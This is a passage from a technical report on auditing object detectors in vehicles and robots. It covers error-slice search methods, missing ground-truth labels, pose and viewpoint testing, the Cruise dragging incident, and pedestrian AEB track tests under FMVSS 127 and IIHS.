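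One family of methods groups similar images and picks out the groups with many errors. To compare images, these methods use a neural network that converts each one into a long list of numbers, called its features, which are similar for similar images. Domino, one such method, uses features that place images and text in a common space, which helps describe each group in words. FACTS first trains the model in a way that exaggerates its reliance on misleading cues, such as the water behind a waterbird, so that the affected images are easier to separate.

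A cluster may have no obvious meaning, so someone has to work out what its members have in common. The network may also give wheelchair users and cyclists nearly the same features, in which case no cluster will isolate the wheelchair users. Domino and FACTS were also designed for classifying whole images, not for scenes where a detector misses one pedestrian out of twenty. To try FACTS on object detection, Zhang and colleagues had to mark an entire image as wrong if any box in it was wrong.

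Another family of methods, which includes HiBug2, searches for combinations of tags with high error rates. A vision-language model, which answers written questions about images, first tags each object with properties such as "side view" or "dark". The tags themselves describe each slice, but the number of combinations grows quickly as tags are added. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, HiBug2 produced 3,666 candidate slices, of which 2,770 combined three tags. A language model used as a judge matched only 36% of the candidate slices to a known failure.

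Tags also lose the relations between objects. The tags "bicycle" and "partly hidden" do not record that the rider is hiding the bicycle, which a developer needs to know to collect more examples.

### How GH-ESD tests a hypothesis

Zhang and colleagues, who work at Apple, designed GH-ESD to test whole sentences instead of tags. Suppose a detector sometimes misses bicycles.

First, a language model receives a short description of the task and lists reasons a detector might fail, such as "bicycle lying on the ground" or "bicycle at night". The model generates these hypotheses from general knowledge, without using the data.

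A second set of hypotheses comes from the images. A vision-language model captions individual objects in a sample of the images, and a language model turns the properties that recur in the captions into hypotheses. These hypotheses may reflect peculiarities of this dataset.

The software then compares every hypothesis with every object. It gives the vision-language model the image, the object's box and the hypothesis, and asks whether they match. Before the model answers, it assigns a number to each possible next word. GH-ESD takes the numbers for "yes" and "no" and converts them into a matching score between 0 and 1:

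$$c = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}} .$$

If $z_{\text{yes}}$ is 2 and $z_{\text{no}}$ is 0, the score is 0.88. The score lets the software treat a bicycle half hidden behind its rider differently from one with only a pedal covered.

Finally, GH-ESD checks whether errors become more common as the score rises. It discards objects with a score of 0.5 or less, sorts the rest, and moves a window along the sorted list. In each window it fits a line to error against score, and it accepts the hypothesis if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2. If a detector misses 10% of the bicycles with scores near 0.5 and 40% of those near 1, the slope is about $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$, so GH-ESD accepts the hypothesis.

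This test is meant to reject hypotheses that the vision-language model has matched to the wrong objects, because such matches should not produce a steady rise in errors. But the test uses the steepest window, which can contain as few as five objects, and a steep slope among so few can easily be luck. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rank correlation with a significance test, which is easier to defend in an audit. It performed about equally well, and the result held after they corrected for testing many hypotheses.

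### What its benchmark measured

Zhang and colleagues needed a dataset with known error slices to compare methods. They ran four detectors on just over 12,000 public images and pooled the misses and false alarms. Three experienced researchers studied the errors and wrote 21 hypotheses about detection errors, such as "closed umbrella missed" and "dumpster mistaken for a truck". Annotators then spent 1,500 hours checking which objects fitted each hypothesis.

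The main measure, precision at 10, is the share of the ten objects a method ranks highest for a slice that really belong to that slice. GH-ESD averaged 0.73 and HiBug2 0.63. FACTS scored only 0.28, though it was used outside its intended purpose. For misses alone, GH-ESD scored 0.79 and HiBug2 0.72.

These results don't show that GH-ESD can find unexpected blind spots. In the last step of building the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues replaced the detectors' output with the ground truth for every object outside the predefined slices, which erased all other errors. The benchmark therefore tests only whether a method can recover failures that experts have already listed, because it contains no real, unlisted failures.

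Erasing these errors may even have led to a misleading rejection. Zhang and colleagues present "very distant cars" as a hypothesis that GH-ESD correctly rejected, because errors did not rise consistently with the score. But none of the 21 hypotheses concerns distance. If this example came from the cleaned benchmark, most misses of distant cars would already have been removed.

A method can also score well on precision at 10 when it finds the right objects but describes them wrongly. For the slice "person in the car missed", the best match from GH-ESD was "out of focus person", which scored 0.9. A developer who trusted that description would collect blurred pictures of pedestrians and might never photograph people in cars.

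Hypotheses from the language model's general knowledge reached 0.62 on their own, those from captions reached only 0.21, and both together reached 0.73. Most of the performance thus came from failures that a well-read engineer might also have thought of. Captions, the source that could reveal something peculiar to the data, added the remaining 0.11.

Zhang and colleagues also used a slice to improve a detector. They fine-tuned one copy on ordinary bicycle images and another with extra weight on images likely to contain a bicycle partly hidden by a person. Mean average precision for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 28.6 in the first copy and to 33.6 in the second. The larger gain suggests that the slice described a real weakness. But they also trained the second copy at five times the learning rate, which may explain part of the difference.

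The method can't discover failures that rarely appear in the data. When Zhang and colleagues tested "cars occluded severely by trees", they had too few examples to reach a conclusion. They accept that the list of hypotheses can never be complete. Their practical tool lets engineers suggest and select hypotheses before the software tests them. An auditor can use the tool to extend a hazard list, but finding nothing new doesn't mean the detector has no other blind spots.

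### Objects missing from the ground truth

All these searches begin with errors that someone has already recorded. If annotators draw boxes on the same camera images the detector uses, they will overlook some people the camera didn't capture clearly. Those people have no box, so the evaluator can't count them as missed.

Suppose 100 pedestrians walk along an unlit road. Annotators find 70 of them in the images, and the detector finds 63 of those 70 and none of the other 30. The reported detection rate is 90%, while the true rate is 63%. This error is largest where the sensors perform worst. A better detector could even receive a lower score, because the evaluator would count finding one of the 30 unlabelled people as a false alarm.

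Labelling rules add to the problem by deliberately excluding difficult objects. Li and colleagues labelled only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall with little or no occlusion, Hüger left out objects marked as unclear, and Sharma and colleagues skipped people too small to identify. Such rules are reasonable for a research comparison, since nobody can judge the age of a person who is barely visible. But an audit that follows them should report how many objects it excluded, because its detection rate applies only to people who were easy enough to label.

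Many developers save time by having software propose boxes for annotators to correct. Annotators will usually fix a badly placed box, but they can easily overlook a person who has no box. If the software resembles the detector under test, the two are likely to miss the same people.

Auditors can look for disagreement between sensors. If the radar tracks something for two seconds and the camera software reports nothing there, a person can review the recording. Many of these cases will be radar reflections from guard rails or drain covers, so each one is only a possible blind spot. This method also can't find objects that both sensors miss.

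An auditor can estimate how many objects that might be. Suppose reviewers confirm 80 pedestrians from the camera and 60 from the radar, with 48 appearing in both. The two sensors together found 92 people. If they miss people independently of each other, the estimated total is

$$N = \frac{80 \times 60}{48} = 100 ,$$

so about eight people escaped both. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. Independence is a generous assumption here, because a person partly hidden by a van is hard for either sensor to detect. When the sensors tend to miss the same people, the true number is higher than the estimate.

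Annotators can label objects that were unclear at first by working backwards from later frames. Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s first detects a pedestrian standing at the kerb 30 m ahead. Two seconds earlier, she was 60 m away and the detector missed her. An annotator can start from the frames where she is clearly visible, follow her back through the recording and add a box to each earlier frame. The annotator must also check whether a parked lorry was hiding her, because otherwise the audit would penalize the detector for missing a pedestrian who was not visible.

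Backward labelling works best for objects that the vehicle approaches. It is less reliable for crossing objects than for parked cars or people waiting at the kerb, because someone who crosses the road far ahead may leave the camera's view before they are clearly visible. A roadside sensor can help, since it may have a close view of a crossing that the car's camera recorded only from a distance.

People can report near misses even when the vehicle's sensors detected nothing. For example, a safety driver might brake for a cyclist the software missed, or a warehouse worker might complain that a robot came too close. The auditor can then find the recording, label the object and search for similar scenes. Systematic reports from Uber's operators could have alerted auditors to the problem of mid-block crossings before the Tempe crash.

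Auditors can't calculate a detection rate from people's reports, because people report only what they notice and nobody counts the uneventful encounters. A miss that alarms nobody, such as when an undetected pedestrian stops in time, will probably go unreported. Auditors can still use each report to define a new slice of the data, then measure the detection rate for that slice on fully labeled recordings.

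## How is detection tested from unusual viewpoints and in unusual poses?

Recordings of ordinary traffic contain very few people lying in the road. To test whether a system would detect one, an auditor usually has to create the images, either by photographing objects in unusual poses or by rendering them with 3D graphics software.

### Why a different view can defeat a detector

A detector learns which patterns in an image go with which label. In street images nearly every pedestrian is upright, with the head at the top and feet on the ground, so a network can do well by learning that arrangement. Ordinary training doesn't ensure that it gives the same answer when the person is lying down. Some pedestrian detectors predict only a person's height and calculate the width from a fixed ratio, so their boxes can't fit someone lying across the road.

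Hiding part of the body also disrupts the pattern detectors have learned. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, miss rates were about 21 percentage points higher when a pedestrian's lower body was hidden and about 5 points higher when the head was hidden. Legs make up roughly half of a person's height, so some of this difference may be because more of the person was hidden.

Moving the sensor changes the view of every object. *Perspective-Invariant 3D Object Detection* (2025) compares lidar recordings from a car, a drone and a four-legged robot. The car's lidar tilts by less than 5°, and most of its points lie slightly below the sensor. Most of the drone's points lie far below its sensor, while most of the robot's lie above, and both machines tilt by up to 20°. A detector trained on car data has learned heights and angles that don't apply to the drone or the robot.

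The researchers compensated by randomly tilting the car data during training and by converting the other machines' laser points to the coordinates of a level sensor at car height. Their full method, which also aligns the network's internal features, raised mean average precision by about 12 points on both the drone and the walking robot. But changing coordinates can't add data for surfaces the laser never reached, such as the doors of a car directly below a drone.

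*Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025) tested 3D detectors trained on one car's camera arrangement on another car's arrangement, and they lost an average of 19.6 points of mean average precision. The loss was about the same in both directions, so it came from the change in arrangement and not from one arrangement being worse for training. More of the scene is also hidden from lower cameras, which retraining can't fix.

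### Two early tests

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, rendered 3D models of 30 objects found around roads, such as a school bus and a fire truck, at random positions and rotations on a plain background. They gave the images to Inception-v3, a Google network that assigns a photograph one of 1,000 labels and was trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs. For the median object, the network labelled only 3.09% of the random poses correctly.

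From 36 ordinary views of each object, the network labelled 83% of the renders correctly, slightly more than its 77% on ImageNet photographs, so poor graphics do not explain its 3.09% accuracy on random poses. That figure does not estimate how often a car's software would fail, because the random poses included vehicles upside down in mid-air, and many objects were so far from the camera that they appeared small. The correct answers were concentrated among the closer objects.

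In a second experiment, which isolates rotation better, Alcorn and colleagues started from poses that the network labelled correctly and changed one angle at a time. When they tipped the object forwards or backwards by a random amount, the network failed in a median of 83% of cases, and a tip of about 8° could be enough. Turning the object about its vertical axis caused failures in 69%. This fits the training data, since photographers often photograph a bus from different sides but rarely see one tipped onto its front end.

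The object detector YOLOv3 also mislabelled 75.5% of the poses the researchers tried on it. They had chosen these poses because Inception-v3 got them wrong with high confidence, so YOLOv3's failure rate on random poses could be quite different.

Retraining another network on the difficult poses helped much less with new objects than with the ones it had trained on. Its error rate on new poses of the same 30 objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%, but on seven objects it had not trained on, the error rate was still 89.2%. An auditor checking a repair therefore needs to test objects that the developer did not use for retraining.

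For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid 5,982 people to photograph household objects at home. A phone app showed each person how to turn the object, which room to use and where to hold the camera. The researchers randomized these instructions across 50 rotations, three viewpoints and four kinds of room. After checking every picture, they kept 50,000 images of 313 kinds of object.

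Six networks trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on these photographs than on ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object. Seven people scored about 95% in a preliminary test. Barbu and colleagues call the networks detectors, but the task was to label a whole image. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) reports that cropping each picture to the object raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points, though it remained below the ImageNet level. Part of the original drop therefore came from the difficulty of picking out the object in a room rather than from its pose.

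To separate the causes, Barbu and colleagues ranked the settings from best to worst for each kind of object and then averaged the rankings. The best and worst rotations differed by 20 points, and the best and worst viewpoints by 15. Ranking exaggerates such differences because it includes chance variation. Each kind of object has about 160 pictures, or about 53 for each of the three viewpoints. At 29% accuracy, chance alone would separate the best viewpoint from the worst by roughly 10 points. The overall drop does not depend on the ranking, but the evidence that viewpoint caused a large part of it is weaker than the 15-point difference suggests.

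### How far the weakness persists

Larger training sets have helped with unusual poses. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) describes very large networks, one trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, as "quite robust" to such poses. But Ollikka and Abbas (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, found that most of the networks they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, were still brittle, while Gemini 1.5 did very well. People also did well, but their accuracy fell to the level of the networks when the experimenters gave them less time to look at each image.

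Newer tests mostly measure how well vision-language models reason about viewpoint. In *4MT-VLM* (2026), a model has to recognize a scene layout it has already seen, sometimes after the camera has moved around the scene.

| Change of viewpoint | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 35% | 35% | 10% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65% | 45% | 50% | 15% | 45% |
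| All models pooled | 61% | 32% | 21% | 15% | 23% |

The test has only 100 trials, so a difference of 5 or 10 points between two models means little, but the drop in performance from 0° to 135° is far larger. The models also tended to fail on the same trials, so a second model would be a poor check on the first.

*Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) reports that 12 models averaged 87.8% accuracy in recognizing whether an object had turned but were bad at estimating how far. Plummer (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Orienting*, found that 24 models performed close to random guessing on questions about which way objects faced. A system can detect a forklift without identifying which way it faces, so these results do not show that the models would miss it. They matter more for predicting where the forklift will go.

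The evidence for robots comes from tests of whole tasks. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites tests of networks that turn camera images and instructions directly into a robot's movements. Success rates fell from over 90% to below 30% when the testers changed the camera's position or angle. Success rates alone can't be used to tell whether a robot failed because it missed an object or because it aimed its arm badly.

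The sensitivity of current systems to camera position is well documented, but the evidence on unusual poses is older and more mixed. None of these studies systematically measures where a current road detector misses a fallen person, so an auditor has to measure this.

### Mapping detection over the viewing sphere

A viewing-sphere test measures the detection rate from many camera positions on an imaginary sphere around an object, with the camera pointing inwards. Azimuth is the camera's angle around the object, elevation is its angle above the horizontal, and the sphere's radius is the camera's distance from the object.

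The auditor first chooses objects and poses from the hazard list. For a car's detector, these might be a person standing, crouching, lying down or partly under a vehicle, and a motorcycle on its side. The auditor needs several examples of each, with different builds, clothes or models. Alcorn and colleagues used a single 3D model for each kind of object, so a quirk of one fire truck model could be mistaken for a weakness on all fire trucks.

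Next comes the grid. With 36 azimuths (every 10°), nine elevations (0° to 80°) and five distances (say 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 m), each pose has

$$36 \times 9 \times 5 = 1{,}620$$

views. The auditor should test every combination. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) uses a finer grid of 72 azimuths for each of 8,200 household objects, but the elevation and lighting vary at random between images. If a network fails at one azimuth there, the elevation or the light may be the real cause.

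A single image of each view shows only whether the detector hit or missed. Twenty renders per view, with different backgrounds and lighting, give a rough detection rate and require 32,400 images per pose. Rendering that many is practical, but taking even one photograph per view would take 27 hours at a minute each, so auditors usually render the full grid and photograph a small part of it.

The auditor then runs the detector at its normal confidence threshold and plots the detection rate against azimuth and elevation, with a separate map for each distance. A map for a person lying down might show a detection rate of 95% from the side and 40% from the feet.

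The auditor has to rule out size before attributing a missed detection to pose. From floor level, a person lying with their feet towards the camera presents an area about 0.5 m wide and 0.3 m high, roughly a sixth of the area they present when standing. As with children and adults, the fair comparison is with a standing person who appears equally large in the image. Apparent size can greatly affect detection. *Robust Computer-Vision based Construction Site Detection for Assistive-Technology Applications* (2025) reports a test on real barriers, signs and scaffolding in which the detection rate fell from 100% within 4 m to 64.3% at 10 m. Objects turned away from the camera also had to be closer before the system detected them.

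Finally, the auditor refines the grid around the failures. A 10° grid can miss a narrow failure, since tipping an object by 8° was enough to make Inception-v3 mislabel it. Covering a weak patch 20° wide and 20° high in steps of 2° takes 121 more views at each distance. Software can also search for failures by making small changes to the pose and following those that make the output worse. When Alcorn and colleagues tried to produce a particular wrong label, this kind of search succeeded in 92% of attempts, against 78% for random search. The extra views belong on the map but not in the overall detection rate, because the auditor chose them for being difficult. A search can also vary the weather and the object's motion, but this requires a full driving simulation.

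### Which views deserve weight

A plain average over the grid would be misleading because it gives too much weight to views from near the top of the sphere. The 36 views at an elevation of 80° lie on a small ring, where each covers only $\cos 80° \approx 0.17$ of the area that a view covers at the equator. Weighting each view by its area corrects this, but the average still includes views from above a pedestrian's head, which a car's camera will hardly ever have.

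The views that deserve most weight are those that the mounted sensor can actually meet. If the camera is at height $h_c$ and the middle of the object is at height $h_o$, a camera at distance $d$ has elevation

$$\varepsilon = \arcsin\frac{h_c - h_o}{d} .$$

If a car's camera is 1.4 m above the road and the middle of a person lying down is at 0.2 m, the elevation is about 7° at 10 m and 37° at 2 m. On flat ground each distance has only one elevation, so the camera can capture only 180 of the 1,620 views. Slopes and braking add some neighbouring views. A drone that changes height could capture nearly all 1,620. A floor robot with its camera at 0.3 m views a standing person from below, at about −17° from 2 m away, so its grid has to include negative elevations.

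*View Invariant Learning for Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments* (2025) tests navigation software in simulation with 81 combinations of camera height and angle, then with the camera positions of real robots. In the first test, the success rate of an existing system had a standard deviation of about 10.5 points across the combinations. The second test would be more informative for someone buying one of those robots.

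Weighting views only by how often they occur would give almost no weight to views of people lying against the bumper. An auditor should give such views extra weight for severity. The auditor should also list the worst-detected views that can occur in practice separately, because a weighted average, like any average, can hide a blind spot.

### Checking rendered failures against real objects

A detector may fail on a render because of unrealistic skin, shadows or edges. Alcorn and colleagues tested ordinary views and also made 116 pairs of images, each matching a real photograph with a render of a similar object in the same pose and setting. They judged most of the renders convincing when seen without the photographs. But a render that convinces a person may still affect a network differently from a photograph, so an auditor should compare the detector's output on the two images in each pair.

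Suppose the auditor recreates 50 failed views and 50 successful ones with a real mannequin. If the detector misses the mannequin in 42 of the failed views and three of the successful ones, the map is a good guide to real failures. If it misses only ten of the failed views, most of the failures probably came from the graphics. The successful views should also be checked, because Barbu and colleagues warn that simulated images are much easier for modern networks than real ones. The people they paid to take the ObjectNet photographs could position objects only to within about 20°, so testing failures that occur within a narrower range of angles requires a turntable or a measured frame.

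Software that makes renders look more like photographs can introduce errors. *BodyBridge* (2026) finds that it sometimes turned pedestrians who faced the camera so that they faced away, which would make the ground truth wrong in a pose test. The researchers also trained a detector on images from nine versions of the software, and the versions that best preserved body positions tended to give the best detection on real streets. Even the most faithful version made almost no difference compared with adding no generated images, and less faithful ones made detection worse.

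### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. A filing by Cruise (2024) with the California Public Utilities Commission includes Exponent's report, which relies on data that Cruise supplied.

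The woman was crossing against the signal and had stopped in the lane next to the taxi's, where a human-driven Nissan hit her before the taxi did. Times in the table are relative to when the taxi hit her.

| Seconds | Event | The taxi's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | Pedestrian, correctly tracked |
| −0.78 | She lands face down in the taxi's lane | Label and track intermittent |
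| −0.3 | She is on the road ahead | Last correct "pedestrian" label |
| −0.25 | The taxi starts to brake and steer | Unknown object, occupied space ahead |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph | Side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | No track of her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops | Not yet in an acceptable place to stop |
| 1.83 | The taxi moves off, dragging her | Pulling over |
| 5.8 | The taxi begins its final stop | Wheel speeds do not match |
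| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest | No track of her |

Just before the impact, the taxi's lidar sensors picked up little more than her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and therefore recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side impact the taxi was supposed to pull over to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but an error in its map misplaced the lane's edge, so it drove on.

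A wide-angle camera on the left side had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. The taxi stopped only because its wheels turned at different speeds while her body resisted its movement. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so the system was apparently working as designed.

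Exponent's own figures suggest that the taxi could have avoided the first impact if it had reacted when the Nissan hit the pedestrian, although Exponent concluded that the impact might have been unavoidable even then. The taxi needed about 6.6 m to stop, including the brake delay, and was still more than 20 m from the point of impact when the Nissan hit her. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, also argues that the taxi could have stopped in time, and criticizes the software for driving as if a pedestrian whom a car had just hit a few feet away were no longer there. As in Tempe, the system lost track of a person it had already detected.

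The dragging resulted from an error in the pedestrian's estimated position, which a pose test that scored only the label would have missed. The intermittent label made no difference because, after a collision, the software treated every object other than a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian. A useful test would place a mannequin face down against the bumper and partly under the car, with one leg raised, and score the estimated position as well as the detection. It would also score each sensor separately, because the lidar's view was blocked while the side camera's was not. A better detector could have used the camera's view of the pedestrian's legs, but it could not have restored the missing lidar points.

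It is unclear why the software failed to track the legs. They may not have looked enough like a pedestrian, or the software may have discarded detections so close to the car. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) criticized the public version of Exponent's report for its heavy redactions, which hide even the number of cameras.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit for driverless operation on 24 October 2023. It accused the company of not disclosing the dragging when they met the day after the crash. Cruise said it had played the full video, but its lawyers found that connection problems had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly, and that nobody from Cruise had pointed out the dragging. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation, and a safety recall followed. The permit suspension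 was partly a response to Cruise's conduct after the crash, and it is not evidence that the department had independently tested the taxi's perception.

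## How are crossing objects tested on tracks and in simulation?

A pose test scores a detector on still images. In a track test, a complete car drives towards a moving dummy, and the testers record whether the car stops in time. This tests detection, tracking, prediction and braking together. Track tests are slow, so they cover few conditions. Simulation covers many more, but the accuracy of its results is limited by how well it imitates real sensors.

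### How a track test works

The US rule on AEB, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, describes its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The text is in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, under *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*.

In one test, an adult mannequin with moving legs stands 4 m to the right of the car's path. The car approaches in a straight line at a constant speed of up to 60 km/h. Three to four seconds before the expected impact, the mannequin starts to cross the path at a right angle, moving at 5 km/h. The test driver releases the accelerator when the car gives a warning or starts to brake, but does not touch the brake pedal.

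The testers time the mannequin so that the car would hit it at a chosen point if nobody braked. The rule defines this point by its overlap, the percentage of the car's width that the mannequin has crossed. At 50% the mannequin is in the middle of the car's front, and at 25% from the right it has crossed a quarter of the width.

The overlap determines how long the mannequin is in front of the car. If the car is 1.8 m wide and travelling at the top test speed of 60 km/h, a mannequin at 25% overlap enters its path about 0.3 seconds before impact, when the car is 5 m away. At 50% overlap, the distance is about 11 m. Even with hard braking at 9 m/s², the car needs about 15 m to stop, so it will fail both tests at this speed unless it starts braking while the mannequin is still beside its path.

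The crossing test with the tightest timing uses a child mannequin that walks out from behind two parked cars (soft replicas, in practice). Based on the positions in the rule, at the top test speed of 50 km/h the child comes into view roughly 1.6 seconds before impact, when the test car is about 23 m away. Braking at 9 m/s² takes 11 m, which leaves the software and brakes about 0.9 seconds to respond.

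The car passes only if it does not touch the mannequin. Slowing from 60 km/h to 5 km/h before impact is still a failure, although it could save a real pedestrian's life. The tester may pick any speed in the range, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune the system to a few known test points. The rule does not specify the number of runs, and AEB does not behave identically every time. A car that hits the mannequin in one run out of five will still pass a single run 80% of the time.

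### The reflective clothing experiment

Tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, show how much a track result can depend on what the dummy wears. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes the IIHS tests on three 2023 models, the Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. Each car drove at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards an adult dummy crossing its path at right angles.

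The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket over black trousers, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The strips were placed much like those on road workers' clothing. The reflective material sends headlight beams back towards the car. The crosswalk was either unlit or lit at 10 or 20 lux. Federal guidance recommends 20 lux.

The table gives the average reduction in speed before the car reached the dummy, with low-beam headlights. A reduction of 100% means the car stopped in time.

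| Dummy's clothing | CR-V, unlit | CR-V, 10 lux | CR-V, 20 lux | CX-5, unlit | CX-5, 10 lux | CX-5, 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% | 9% | 39% | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| White | 0% | 95% | 62% | 38% | 33% | 32% |
| Reflective jacket | 0% | 0% | 0% | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| Reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers also tried high beams, but only with black clothing on the unlit crosswalk. The CR-V then slowed by 40% and the CX-5 by 68%.

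Overall, the CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the CX-5 in 88%. The Forester hit it once, after slowing by more than 80%, when the dummy wore reflective strips under 10 lux.

Neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 slowed for the strips under any lighting. People recognize a moving pattern of reflective strips as a person, but David Kidd, who ran the study, thinks it probably confused the cars' sensors. Outsiders can't confirm this without the cars' logs.

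The smaller differences in the table are less reliable because each condition seems to have had very few runs. The Forester's average with the strips under 10 lux was 82%. If a second run in that condition had ended in a full stop, the average would have been at least 90%, so the 82% apparently comes from a single run. The CR-V's drop from 95% to 62% when the light increased may therefore be due to chance. Averages also don't show differences between runs, since 62% could mean moderate braking every time or a full stop in some runs and hardly any braking in others.

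Tests of three models show that some cars on sale have this weakness and that a production system can largely avoid it, as the Forester's did. Three models are too few to show how common the weakness is or which clothing is safest, since the CR-V did best with white clothing and the CX-5 mostly did better with the jacket.

The results also call into question how far a rating applies beyond the test conditions. The CR-V had earned "advanced", the second-highest grade, in IIHS's night-time evaluation, which uses dummies in black shirts and blue trousers. Buyers could not have learned from that grade that the car might fail to slow for a road worker.

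### What crash records add

Crash records show whether AEB helps with real pedestrians, whatever they are wearing. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) describes a study of nearly 1,500 police-reported pedestrian crashes involving cars from model years 2017 to 2020. Jessica Cicchino compared the same models with and without pedestrian AEB, accounting for headlight quality and drivers' age and sex. Cars with the system had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes.

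For nearly 650 of the crashes, she had details of the lighting, the speed limit and the car's movement.

| Condition | Effect of pedestrian AEB on the odds of a crash |
|---|---|
| Daylight | 32% lower |
| Artificial light at dawn, dusk or night | 33% lower |
| Night, no street lights | No difference |
| Speed limit 25 mph or less | 32% lower |
| Speed limit 30–35 mph | 34% lower |
| Speed limit 50 mph or more | No reduction |
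| Car turning | No reduction |

The overall 27% hides the result for unlit roads, which is important because three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night.

Darkness alone may not explain why the systems did not help on unlit roads in the crash data. Unlit roads are often fast roads, and the systems did not help on fast roads either. The 650 crashes were also divided among several conditions, so the analysis could have missed a modest benefit on unlit roads.

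Track tests are better at separating the causes, because the speed stays the same. IIHS put eight small SUVs through its daytime pedestrian test in full darkness. Seven generally did worse. They typically dropped from "superior" to "advanced" with high beams, and to "basic", the lowest of the three grades, with low beams. The eighth, a Volkswagen Taos that relied on radar alone, did about as well in the dark as in daylight, but it was the worst of the eight in daylight. Good headlights didn't guarantee a good result, and a Toyota C-HR with poor headlights beat every other car on low beams.

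The crash study covers older cars, and Cicchino's colleague David Aylor noted that the better night-time systems were too new to be included. But the 2023 CR-V and CX-5 still performed poorly in tests with a dummy dressed in black on an unlit crosswalk.

### What the official tests leave out

FMVSS 127 includes four test setups in which a pedestrian crosses the road. Its other pedestrian tests use a mannequin that stands in the car's path or walks along it.

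| Mannequin | Comes from | Walking speed | Overlap | Car's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Right | 5 km/h | 25% | 10–60 km/h | Daylight |
| Adult | Right | 5 km/h | 50% | 10–60 km/h | Daylight, and darkness with low and high beams |
| Adult | Left | 8 km/h | 50% | 10–60 km/h | Daylight |
| Child behind parked cars | Right | 5 km/h | 50% | 10–50 km/h | Daylight |

Only one of the four crossing tests in FMVSS 127 takes place in the dark. None of the night tests includes a child, a partly hidden pedestrian or anyone coming from the left. The pedestrian in Tempe came from the left at night, and the car was travelling at about 71 km/h. The rule requires pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB) to work at speeds up to 73 km/h, but none of the crossing tests goes above 60 km/h.

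The rule also omits light levels between day and night. Daylight tests need at least 2,000 lux and dark tests at most 0.2 lux, which excludes dusk, nearly every lit street, and the 10 and 20 lux levels that IIHS used. The road must be dry, there can be no rain or fog, and testers may not drive towards or away from a low sun. These limits make results repeatable, but they exclude conditions that are hard for cameras.

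Every mannequin crosses at 90° in front of a car driving straight. The tests leave out turning cars, for which Cicchino found no benefit from AEB, and fast objects that approach from the side. An object on a collision course stays at the same angle from the car's direction of travel. The largest such angle in these tests is about 39°, when the mannequin moves at 8 km/h and the car at 10 km/h. For a cyclist and a car both travelling at 20 km/h, the angle would be 45°.

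The US rule's targets include no cyclists or wheelchair users, and the target vehicle always faces the same way as the car. *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (IIHS, 2025) describes a newer vehicle test with the same limit on direction, in which cars approach a car, a motorcycle and a semitrailer from behind, in the same lane, at up to 43 mph. Cars had the most trouble with the motorcycle. In the 43 mph runs, even the cars rated "acceptable" all hit it, some at more than 25 mph. A car could do well in both the US rule's tests and the IIHS test and still not respond to a trailer across the road, as in Delray Beach.

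FMVSS 127 includes two false-alarm tests. In one, the car drives over a steel plate, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. It travels at 80 km/h in both tests and must not brake hard. Neither test includes a person who walks up to the kerb and stops. The rule also forbids testing under bridges and overhead signs. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking "has not progressed" as expected* mentions lorry drivers' reports of false braking triggered by the shadow of an overpass. The rule doesn't apply to heavy lorries, but a car with the same fault would pass its false-alarm tests.

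Euro NCAP tests some conditions that FMVSS 127 leaves out. Frontal collisions account for 60 of the 100 crash-avoidance points in its 2026 rating, according to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*. The tests follow the *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), which took effect in January and reached version 1.2 in July. Laboratories also verify manufacturers' claims about performance under varied conditions. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) lists variations in speed, starting position, roadside clutter, obstruction and glare. In one variation, an adult pedestrian crosses from the kerb side at 8 km/h with an overlap of 25%. FMVSS 127 tests that overlap only at 5 km/h, and it excludes low sun and most roadside objects. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Low Speed Collisions* (2026) adds a cyclist who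 rides out from behind an obstruction.

A car that does badly in Euro NCAP's tests loses points but can still go on sale, while cars will have to meet FMVSS 127 to be sold in the United States.

### When the US rule takes effect

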